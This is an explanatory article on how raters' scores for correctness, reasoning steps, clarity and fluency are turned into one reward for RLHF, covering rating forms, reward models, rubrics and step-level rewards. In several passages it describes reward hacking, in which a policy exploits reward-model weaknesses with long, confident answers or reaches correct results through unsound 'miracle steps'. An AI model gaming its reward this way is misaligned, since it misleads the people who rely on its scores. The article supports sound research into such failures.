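# Rating model answers on logic, reasoning steps, clarity and fluency: how conflicting criteria shape a reward model

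## How ratings of an answer become a training reward

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to write by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. At that stage, a model can continue a sentence but answers questions unreliably, so its developers train it further. In one part of this training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters read and judge the model's answers.

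Developers often want raters to judge several qualities of an answer at once, including whether the argument is right, whether its steps are sound, whether a reader can follow it, and whether it reads well. These qualities are called criteria, though research papers also call them attributes, dimensions or aspects. Criteria can conflict, most obviously when a well-written answer rests on a bad argument. Training still reduces the judgments to a single number for each answer, which doesn't show the conflict.

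### From ratings to a trained model

The standard procedure has three stages, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains for statisticians. First, developers show the language model questions with good answers, which it learns to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). Second, the model writes two or more answers to the same question and raters say which they prefer. Developers use this preference data to train a reward model, a second model that reads a question and an answer and predicts how good raters would find the answer. Most reward models return a single number, but some return one for each criterion. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. In this role the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning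 term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are complete answers.

Reward models are used mostly because there are too many answers for raters to score themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that shares its title with the survey, reports that InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, 33,000 prompts (questions or instructions) for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. InstructGPT was the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training. Raters ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Once trained on these rankings, the reward model could score whatever the policy wrote without a rater.

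Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs and added a stage of training on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason mainly from such problems, but its final training stage combined them with reward models for general preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

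### Four criteria and two answers

Logical correctness means that the conclusion is true and follows from what precedes it. To score reasoning steps, a rater checks whether the answer shows its intermediate steps and whether they are valid, relevant and sufficient. Clarity is how easily the intended reader can follow and check the answer. Fluency is how grammatical and natural the language is, regardless of the content.

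One school problem is to find the average speed of a train that covers half its route at 30 km/h and half at 60 km/h. Answer A gives its reasoning in well-written sentences: the train travels equal distances at two speeds, the mean of 30 and 60 is 45, and the average speed is therefore 45 km/h. Answer B reads, in full: "120 km say, 2 h plus 1 h, so 40."

B is right. On a route of 120 km the train needs two hours for the first 60 km and one hour for the rest, and 120 km in three hours makes 40 km/h. (Any other length gives the same result.) A goes wrong because the train spends twice as long at the lower speed, so the two speeds do not count equally. Suppose a rater scores both answers from 0 to 4:

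| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 1 | 4 |
| Reasoning steps | 2 | 3 |
| Clarity | 4 | 2 |
| Fluency | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Answer A gets one point for logical correctness because its conclusion follows from its mistaken idea of an average. It gets two points for its steps because it shows them all and the arithmetic is correct, although the key step is invalid. Answer B loses one point for its steps because it leaves out the division, and two for clarity because the reader has to guess where the 120 comes from. Other raters might differ by a point on some of these scores.

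An answer can also meet one criterion and fail another in other ways. The bare answer "40" is correct but shows no steps. Someone who correctly works out three hours and then gets the division wrong has sound steps almost to the end but a false conclusion. Extra steps can make an argument more complete but the text harder to follow. Clarity also depends on the reader. A physics teacher may find B clear enough, but a child of eleven probably won't. Developers sometimes train separate reward models for correct results and sound steps. Lambert describes the first as judging whether an answer ends up correct and the second as judging whether its reasoning steps are sound.

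Real ratings show a similar gap between substance and presentation. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had raters score about 21,000 answers, most of them by language models, from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Of the five, coherence is the closest to clarity and fluency, though it is not quite the same as either. Coherence averaged 3.64 and correctness 2.96, and the standard deviation for correctness was about twice as large (1.27 against 0.65). Many answers must have been coherent but partly or wholly wrong. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers already noted that the stronger ones no longer had trouble with coherence.

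A program could mark the train problem by comparing the final number with 40, but this wouldn't assess the explanation, and most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. A comparison such as A against B involves a matter of fact as well as matters of taste. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that goes with the textbook, therefore simplifies a little in presenting preferences as what developers turn to where no right answer exists.

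Raters may also use a rubric, a written list of criteria that is more specific than four scales and often assigns weights. For the train problem, a rubric might award three points for reaching 40 km/h and one for dividing total distance by total time. A language model can also take the human rater's place, in which case it is called a judge model. The textbook reprints the instructions for one from a chat test named MT-Bench. The judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard length, and return a verdict of A, B or a tie. It therefore combines six criteria into one verdict, much as human raters do. Judge models make ratings cheap to collect in bulk, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes the risk that the training data takes on the judge's biases.

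### From verdicts to scores

Suppose a rater has to pick one of the two answers and picks B. The record now holds a question, a winner and a loser, and developers have to get scores out of many thousands of such records. The standard tool is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

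P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

With equal rewards the chance is one half. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, a lead of two points to 88 and of three to 95. (These points belong to the model's own scale and have nothing to do with the rater's 0 to 4.)

To build the reward model, developers often take a language model and replace its output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score. They then train the whole network to maximize the probability of the recorded verdicts. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(winner beats loser). It is 0.69 if the model scores both answers equally, 0.13 if the winner leads by two points and 2.13 if the loser leads by two, so the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly influence the fit most.

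The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding five points to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does adding a different amount for each question, as Wang and colleagues point out. Rewards can therefore be compared only between answers to the same question. If an answer about trains gets a reward of 3 and a poem gets 2, it doesn't follow that the answer about trains is better.

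The records also don't include the raters' reasons. B's win is equally consistent with raters liking correct arithmetic and with their liking short answers, and other pairs are needed to tell the two apart. Liu and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. Fitting it then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences in those features between winner and loser.

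Recording only which answer won also leaves out how strongly the rater preferred it. For Llama 2, Meta tried to include this information by training the reward model to separate the two answers' scores by a wider margin when raters reported a stronger preference. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk as training grew larger. Scoring each answer separately provides more detail, but according to Lambert, almost everyone in practice trains on which answer won and keeps the ratings only as supplementary data.

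Developers who do want to use the separate scores can add them up. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give the common rule as a weighted sum, which for four criteria reads

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

where each s is the score on one criterion and each w its weight, that is, how much the criterion counts. If every weight is 1, A earns 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 and B earns 4 + 3 + 2 + 2. Both come to 11, and the sum cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Counting logical correctness twice puts B ahead by 15 to 12. Counting fluency twice instead puts A ahead by 15 to 13, with no change in the answers or in what the rater thought of them.

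### Why training needs one number

Could training not simply use all four scores? It helps to look at what the last stage does with a score. In its simplest form the update to the policy is a product:

change to the policy ∝ score × (direction that makes this answer more probable)

The update direction covers all the language model's adjustable parameters, often billions of them, while the score is a single number. A positive score makes the model more likely to write the answer again, and a negative score makes it less likely. An update can't make the same answer both more and less probable, so conflicting scores on the four criteria must be combined into one before the update. Some algorithms delay this step. GDPO, for example, rescales the reward on each criterion separately, then combines the results before the update.

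Many algorithms also compare an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers. GRPO, a widely used one, takes a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If A and B are the only answers in the group and have 11 points each, both come out at zero, and the policy learns nothing from the fact that one of them is right. In a larger group, their results would still be equal. Yuan and colleagues make the same point with three rewards, for accuracy, format and length. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format can each total 1, and the learning algorithm then cannot distinguish them.

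Standard RLHF also assigns one reward to the whole answer. If A earns a high reward, training reinforces its false step about averaging along with its graceful sentences.

Lambert doubts that a single number can represent preferences. The usual justification is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one quantity, utility, can represent all of a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions, such as never being circular. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because raters' preferences drift, depend on context and framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions. The last objection is weaker than the others. A rater who always knew how much fluency makes up for how much error could compare answers consistently, and one number would represent that rater's choices well enough. Using one number becomes a problem when a rater has no settled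 trade-off between the criteria, or when two raters have different ones.

Since the reward is only an estimate of quality, developers keep the policy on a leash. They maximise

average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the model as it stood after the imitation stage, and τ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from where it began and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. This is reward hacking: the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. One of the textbook's examples is a model that learns to write long, confident-sounding answers, which score well and help nobody more than before. A reward model that overvalues polish would pull a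 policy towards answers like A.

### Where the conflict gets settled

Whether A or B is the better answer still has to be decided, and this can happen at four stages. The rating form may set a priority, for instance that an answer with a false conclusion gets a low rating however well it reads. If the form leaves this open, each rater decides alone how much polish makes up for an error. When the reward model is trained, it is fitted to give the scores that best predict a large set of verdicts, some of which conflict. And if developers keep a separate score for each criterion, the aggregation rule, the formula that merges the scores into one reward, sets how many points of fluency make up for a lost point of logic.

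## What the rating form asks: scales, definitions and priorities

Designers of a rating form first choose between one overall verdict and a separate score for each criterion. An overall verdict on the train problem records only A or B. Separate scores take longer to give, but they show the conflict between A's 1 for logical correctness and its 4 for fluency.

*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites 2020 work in which Stiennon and colleagues identified accuracy, coverage and coherence as components of a summary's overall quality. For long answers to questions, other researchers chose relevance, factuality and completeness. NVIDIA created the HelpSteer dataset to offer a list that would suit most tasks and to address a known problem with overall verdicts. Longer answers often win, so a reward model trained on verdicts alone may learn to favour length.

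### The HelpSteer form

One of NVIDIA's own models wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Raters scored the answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and the guidelines describe every level in words. Shortened, the descriptions are:

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Mostly misses it, but has some small use | Partly useful, misses the overall goal in some way | Mostly what the user wanted | Completely in the spirit of the request |
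| Correctness | All wrong, or task not attempted | Some correct parts, mostly wrong or incomplete | Mix of correct and incorrect, may lack details | Mostly accurate, a little missing, nothing misleading | Fully accurate, nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Mostly hard to follow, contradictions throughout | A little unclear, some confusing passages | Clear except in one or two places | Perfectly clear and self-consistent |
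| Complexity | Children can understand it | Needs some schooling | Needs a high school education | A student of the subject could have written it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | As short as possible | Short, but could lose some words | Average for the question | Long, but could be longer | Very long or detailed for the question |

The last two criteria describe an answer without grading its quality, so a 4 is no better than a 0. Raters score verbosity relative to the question, so two answers of the same length can get different scores if they respond to different questions.

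None of the five exactly matches any of the four criteria in the train example. Correctness includes completeness, so a low score can mean that an answer contains a false statement or leaves something out. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, the prompt is to summarise a passage about blue light in two sentences, and one sample answer copies the passage's first sentence. It gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. The copied sentence doesn't contradict the passage, so it must have lost points for correctness by leaving things out and not doing the task.

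Coherence is just as broad. It covers clarity, consistency of style, logical flow and the absence of repetition, so it mixes clarity and fluency with a little reasoning. The form has no separate rating for reasoning steps. Answer A's invalid step counts as a mistake under correctness. Answer B could lose a point for the division it leaves out, either under correctness, as a missing detail, or under coherence, as a gap that is hard to follow. A might get 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, since its reasoning is easy to follow even though it reaches the wrong conclusion. B might get 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence.

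A single rater scored each HelpSteer answer. For HelpSteer2, the successor dataset, Wang and colleagues kept the five criteria but used at least three raters per answer, adding two more when the first three disagreed widely on helpfulness. They also clarified the guidelines as disputes came up, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of a conversation into account. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.79 in the finished dataset for correctness, and from 0.17 to 0.43 for coherence.

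Some of that rise occurred because the researchers kept only the three ratings closest to each other and discarded about half of all annotations. The gap between the two criteria is harder to explain. Raters may disagree more about what is clear than about what is correct, or the gap may arise because nearly all the answers were coherent and kappa tends to be low when most scores are at one end of the scale.

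### Scales or comparisons

Scoring each answer separately takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Four answers need 4 ratings or 6 comparisons, and ten answers need 10 ratings or 45 comparisons. But raters use scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 2. HelpSteer2 raters scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, so that a large difference in quality would show up in the scores.

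The raters then compared the two answers directly, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues released these comparisons a few months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). The form had seven options. Raters could mark either answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or say that neither was valid. They also had to write down their reasons. They could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder at small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

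The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair and rounded the result, which still produced a tie, or a score of zero, for 22 per cent of pairs. A tie occurs, for example, when two raters slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second. The researchers left the tied pairs out of the training data.

The comparisons mostly agreed with the scores: preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases. Because the scale has only five levels, many answers of unequal quality get a 3, and a comparison can separate some of them.

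Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, tested rubric scoring against pairwise comparison in law. They recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience and took 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause, from a private collection. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and clarity of reasoning. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task or compared three answers in pairs, without ties. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

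In the comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9 per cent of the time. Rubric totals put it ahead 54.2 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half, which is little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The gap widened when the researchers pooled all the judgments on a task, and the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics.

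Scores on individual rubric lines suggest why the rubrics did so poorly. Yang and colleagues compared the points that pairs of answers from different quality levels received on the same line. About three quarters of these comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better answer scored higher only slightly more often than the worse one (13.3 per cent of all comparisons against 11.1, for excellent and good answers). In a sample of five rubrics, most lines concerned completeness. For example, a line that gives a point for mentioning a filing deadline doesn't distinguish answers that explain what follows from the deadline from those that don't.

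Length may explain much of the success of the comparisons, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of them. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. The share of verdicts for the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, then length contributed half of that drop, 13.3 points, to the original result. That is about two thirds of the excellent answer's original 20.3-point lead over chance. Some of this contribution may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers in other ways.

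The study also provides little evidence on conflicts between criteria. All six qualities rose and fell together, so the lawyers never had to weigh a precise but unclear answer against a clear but imprecise one. The researchers tested answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others only with a judge model, GPT-5.4, which still did better with comparisons (58 per cent against 45).

The agreement figures don't show which method is more reliable, because they use different measures and the lawyers doing comparisons had mostly seen different versions of the answers. A lawyer's comparison matched the majority of the other lawyers' in 66.2 per cent of cases, while agreement on rubric scores was moderate, at 0.442.

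In a cleaner test of agreement, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five criteria, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert both rated and compared the paintings in one category. On a scale where 1 means that all experts rank the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be larger on more subjective criteria. This hints that comparisons might help more with clarity than with correctness, although paintings are very different from model answers.

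Comparisons, however, only rank answers. If two answers to the train problem were both wrong, one would still be preferred, and the record would not show that both were wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order from the comparisons and set the scale using ratings on which the experts had largely agreed.

Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which the two disagreed on a substantial fraction of items, even though the same people supplied both. Some disagreements occur because the scale is too coarse to record a rater's preference between two answers, and some others because raters are inconsistent. But the method can also change what a rater notices. Someone who reads A alone may find its answer of 45 plausible and score it highly, while seeing B's 40 beside it may prompt them to do the sum, since both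 can't be right. Comparison could also hurt B, which may look worse beside A's well-made sentences than it does alone.

### Who rates, and whether they have a preference

HelpSteer used about 200 raters in the United States, who had to pass an English assessment and a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters and filtered out prompts containing code because the raters had no expertise in programming. The lawyers in JudgmentBench could skip tasks outside their field.

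Lawyers with four to seven years in practice followed the intended order, preferring the higher-level answer, in 74.3 per cent of comparisons, while those with 20 years or more did so in 55.7 per cent. Perhaps the senior lawyers were less impressed by length or valued things that the prompt for "excellent" work had left out.

In *Position*, a paper subtitled "RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences", Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether raters' answers reflect real preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many others form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In experiments from 1971, people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option the higher number, which is another possible explanation for the contradictions that Bansal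 and colleagues found. Scores can also differ because raters interpret abstract criteria differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

Part of the paper's evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chat responses on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and then at 15. The dataset had 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated, and in about a fifth of them the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

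Averaging over many raters can reduce such noise if it is random, but it can't remove errors that tend in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a tendency in a second dataset, of harm ratings, where the less consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others did. Leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters, though the remaining verdicts may not be better, and the researchers say the effect on reward models is still an open question.

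They propose checks that survey researchers already use. A developer can repeat some items, reword others and swap the order of the answers, then check whether each rater's responses stay consistent. Responses that don't reflect a preference should count for less or be dropped. If rewording a question changes the ratings, the developer should improve the question. Repeating items won't identify a rater who consistently reads "helpful" in an unintended way, so they also recommend interviews and statistical tests of whether different groups understand a criterion alike. Full checks would be expensive, but they suggest that even a small set of repeated items would be informative.

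The argument applies only in part to the train problem. Whether the answer is 40 is a matter of fact, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But few raters will have considered how many points of fluency make up for a wrong result. A rater who must choose between A and B may decide this on the spot and decide differently the next day. The lawyers in JudgmentBench were told to choose even if it "feels like a coin toss", so that every vote would provide as much information as possible. The recorded votes therefore don't distinguish a guess from a firm conviction. The "slightly better" option in HelpSteer2-Preference at least lets a rater signal doubt.

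### Which criterion wins

A developer can state the trade-off in the instructions instead of leaving it to each rater. HelpSteer's guidelines don't do this. The blue-light example implies that a perfectly coherent answer can still be useless, but each rater decides how much an error should lower the helpfulness score. Longer instructions don't necessarily solve this. When Yang and colleagues used a judge model to check their three quality levels, they told it to prioritize legal accuracy, responsiveness, use of the materials, clarity and judgment, but didn't rank these five qualities.

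For the train problem, an instruction that is silent on priority might read:

*Choose the better answer. Consider whether it is correct, whether its steps are sound, whether it is clear and whether it reads well.*

One that puts correctness first might read:

*Decide whether each answer reaches the correct conclusion. If only one does, choose it, however the two compare otherwise. If both do or neither does, choose the one with the sounder steps, or the clearer one if the steps are equally sound. If you cannot tell, skip the question.*

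The verdicts that each permits depend on what the rater believes about the sum:

| The rater | Silent instruction | Correctness first |
|---|---|---|
| knows that 40 is right | A or B | B only |
| believes that 45 is right | A or B | A only |
| cannot tell | A or B | no verdict |

Under the instruction that doesn't rank the criteria, a rater who knows that A is wrong can still choose it for its explanation, while another can choose B for its result. Both have followed the instruction, so their disagreement isn't a mistake that training or quality control could correct. The second instruction removes this choice between criteria.

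The drawback is that a correct answer nobody can read now beats a clear one with a slip in the last line. A softer rule would cap the overall helpfulness score at 1 for any answer with a false conclusion. This would limit A to 1 but still let raters mark B down if they find it too cryptic to be useful. Neither rule has to change the scores for the separate criteria, so A keeps its 4 for fluency.

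The second row of the table shows the more serious problem. A rater who makes the same mistake as answer A has to choose A under the strict rule, but could still choose B under the instruction that set no priority. Putting correctness first helps only if the raters can do the sum or the developer gives them the correct answer.

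## Rating the argument: final answers and intermediate steps

A rater can use an answer key to check that 40 is right, but not to judge whether the argument for 40 is good. Answer C, a third answer to the train problem, reads: "The mean is 45; the slow half counts for more, so take off 5; 40."

C gives the right speed and, unlike A, states that the train spends more time on the slow half. But its correction of 5 km/h has no basis in the problem. If the two speeds were 20 and 60 km/h, the same method would give 35 km/h, while the true average is 30 km/h.

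C's conclusion is true but doesn't follow from what precedes it, so C meets only half the definition of logical correctness. A rater who checks only the conclusion gives C 4 points, while a rater who checks the inference gives it 1. A, which has the reverse fault, also scores 1. A single correctness score therefore mixes judgments about the result and the argument.

### What an answer key does to a judge

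Giving raters the correct answer helps them judge the result. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested whether it also helps judge models check the steps. Three language models wrote 237 solutions, in numbered steps, to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The researchers used labels from physicists and other language models to establish whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, was the first false one. Eight judge models then looked for errors, with and without the correct answer.

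With the answer, the judges' balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions a judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. Among flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer, the share the judges caught rose by 30 percentage points. The judges showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that, like C, reached the right answer despite an error.

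The researchers then gave seven of the judges wrong answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong result, the share of flawed solutions that judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the correct key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases the judge placed the supposed error in an intermediate step. The judges had largely inferred the quality of the steps from the final answer. A human rater with a key and little time may be tempted to do the same. The researchers also found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

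### Four ways a step can fail

Rating C's argument requires some idea of what a good step is. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sorted the many definitions in use into four criteria. Applied to the train problem, they look like this:

| Criterion | Question for the rater | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does the step agree with the information given? | "The second half is at 80 km/h." |
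| Validity | Is the step free of errors, given what came before? | "The mean of 30 and 60 is 45, so the average speed is 45." |
| Coherence | Do earlier steps supply what this one needs? | "Now divide by 3," when nothing has introduced the 3. |
| Utility | Does the step help to reach the correct answer? | "30 km/h is about 19 miles per hour." |

Coherence is narrower here than on the HelpSteer form, where it also covered style and repetition. Lee and Hockenmaier consider it the most subjective of the four criteria. Two research groups that annotated the same science explanations disagreed on whether an answer needs to state that a thing contains its parts.

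Some researchers call a step valid only if it follows from earlier steps. Others use a looser test and call a step valid if it doesn't contradict earlier ones. C's "take off 5" fails the stricter test but arguably passes the looser one.

Raters can also judge a step's utility in two ways, by asking whether it belongs to a correct solution or how likely someone who continues from it is to reach the correct answer. By the second measure, "take off 5" earns full marks even though it is useless as an argument, because anyone who continues from it will write 40.

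In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied how the quality of steps relates to correct answers. They built two datasets of 100 model-written solutions each, MRa-GSM8K from school word problems and MRa-MATH from harder mathematics problems. Half the solutions in each dataset contained an error. They hired six mathematics education experts, three for each dataset, who marked every step yes or no on relevance and coherence. A relevant step is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of it, so relevance combines groundedness and utility. A coherent step follows logically from the steps before it, which is close to what Lee and Hockenmaier call validity. A solution counted as relevant or coherent only if all its steps did.

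Among the word-problem solutions with at least one invalid step, 52 per cent of those that were relevant and coherent throughout reached the correct answer, compared with 24 per cent of the others. This comparison is based on only about 50 solutions, and the harder set can't add to it because all its solutions end in the correct answer. Labels for relevance and coherence also don't replace a check for errors, since experts judged every step relevant and coherent in some solutions that contained an invalid step.

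Do and colleagues then instructed two reasoning models to keep each step relevant and coherent. Accuracy on two years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, rose by 1.1 points on average, or about a third of a problem. They saw a larger effect when they had judge models rate each step without seeing the later ones, so that the ending couldn't influence the rating. One small model's agreement with the human labels for correctness rose from 63 to 90 per cent on the word problems, but its agreement on relevance and coherence barely changed.

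### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

During training, developers can reward the result, the steps or both. An outcome reward is one score for the whole answer, usually 1 if the final result matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. B and C would earn 1 and A would earn 0. A process reward scores each step given the question and the earlier steps, and usually comes from a process reward model (PRM) trained on step labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a common form of this reward, log q, where q is the PRM's estimated probability that the step is correct. A step with q = 0.9 earns −0.11 and one with q = 0.1 earns −2.30, so a good PRM would penalise C at "take off 5".

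As *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off, outcome rewards are hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Process reward models (PRMs) provide that detail, but their scores are learned and can be biased or exploited.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, express the weakness of outcome rewards as a formula. Suppose a share α of a model's answers is soundly reasoned and correct, and a fraction ε of the remaining answers is correct by luck. Then

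average outcome reward = α + ε(1 − α)

With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.25, the average reward is 0.7, and one in seven of the answers that training reinforces has unsound reasoning.

The best-known early comparisons of rewarding steps with rewarding final answers are by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) cites both as evidence that feedback on steps works better. According to Ye and colleagues, the advantage that Lightman and colleagues found was greatest for tasks such as picking the best of several finished answers. A grader that does well at this won't necessarily do well in training, where the model can adapt to the grader.

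### How often a right answer rests on bad reasoning

The case for rewarding steps is stronger if answers like C are common. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which invalid reasoning behind correct answers reached 51.8 per cent on olympiad-level problems. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, found a much lower figure on 150 logic and mathematics problems, and Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, a high one for a small model:

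| Study | Solutions written by | Who checked the reasoning | What counted as flawed | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 14 models | Gemini 3 Pro | Process score of 3 or less out of 10 | 66 of 996 (6.6%) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models | Physicists and language models | Any false step | 24 of 154 (15.6%) |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Claude | Any flaw | 26.3% |
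| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | A judge model | Any wrong step | 194 of 388 (50%) |

The studies differ in their problems and models, but much of the spread comes from what they count. Zheng and colleagues calculate their process score by multiplying the share of valid steps by ten, then subtracting up to five points for the first error (more if it comes early) and up to three if the solution is longer or shorter than the reference. A solution whose steps all pass can't score below 7, so each of the 66 solutions must have contained a step that the judge rejected. Other correct answers with milder errors may have stayed above the threshold. By contrast, Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim, whether or not it affected the final answer.

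Better models make fewer such errors but still make them. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, picked 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

### Miracle steps and a rubric reward

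Mang and colleagues trained their small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on about 9,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward. Four annotators sorted its solutions that had correct answers but unsound reasoning into six types. Some solutions generalized from a few cases, some divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero, and some contained errors that happened not to affect the result. In a "miracle step", the solution states the correct result without deriving it, as C does with 5.

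To find out where such results come from, the researchers made the model give final answers without working and collected 64 likely candidates for each problem. The correct answer was among the candidates for 83 per cent of problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The model may have memorised some answers before this training began, though the researchers stress that the link is only a correlation.

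They then replaced the outcome reward with a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with items aimed at the failures the annotators had found, and scored sample solutions from 0 to 10. A separate copy of the small model learned to predict these scores and served as the reward model. The rest of the training setup was the same as for the baseline, the outcome-trained model.

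Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent, from 175 to 50. The researchers also counted an AIME 2024 problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The share of problems solved rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. Because one success in 1,024 attempts is enough, this measures what the model can sometimes do and is a poor guide to the quality of a typical single answer.

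Errors that don't affect the result rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this to longer derivations, which leave more room for slips. Of the correct answers that the reward model gave full marks, 17.6 per cent had unsound reasoning. Gemini supplied the training scores and checked the final results. Its checks agreed well with human ones and showed no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But the researchers never had Gemini score solutions without a rubric, so some of the gain may come from Gemini's ability rather than the rubrics.

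### Combining rewards for results and steps

Ye and colleagues kept the outcome reward and used step scores only to decide which answers to train on. In their method, PROF, the model generates more answers to each problem than training will use. A program checks the results, and an existing PRM scores the steps. PROF keeps the correct answers with the highest average step scores, plus either the wrong answers with the lowest averages or a random selection of wrong answers, while balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers.

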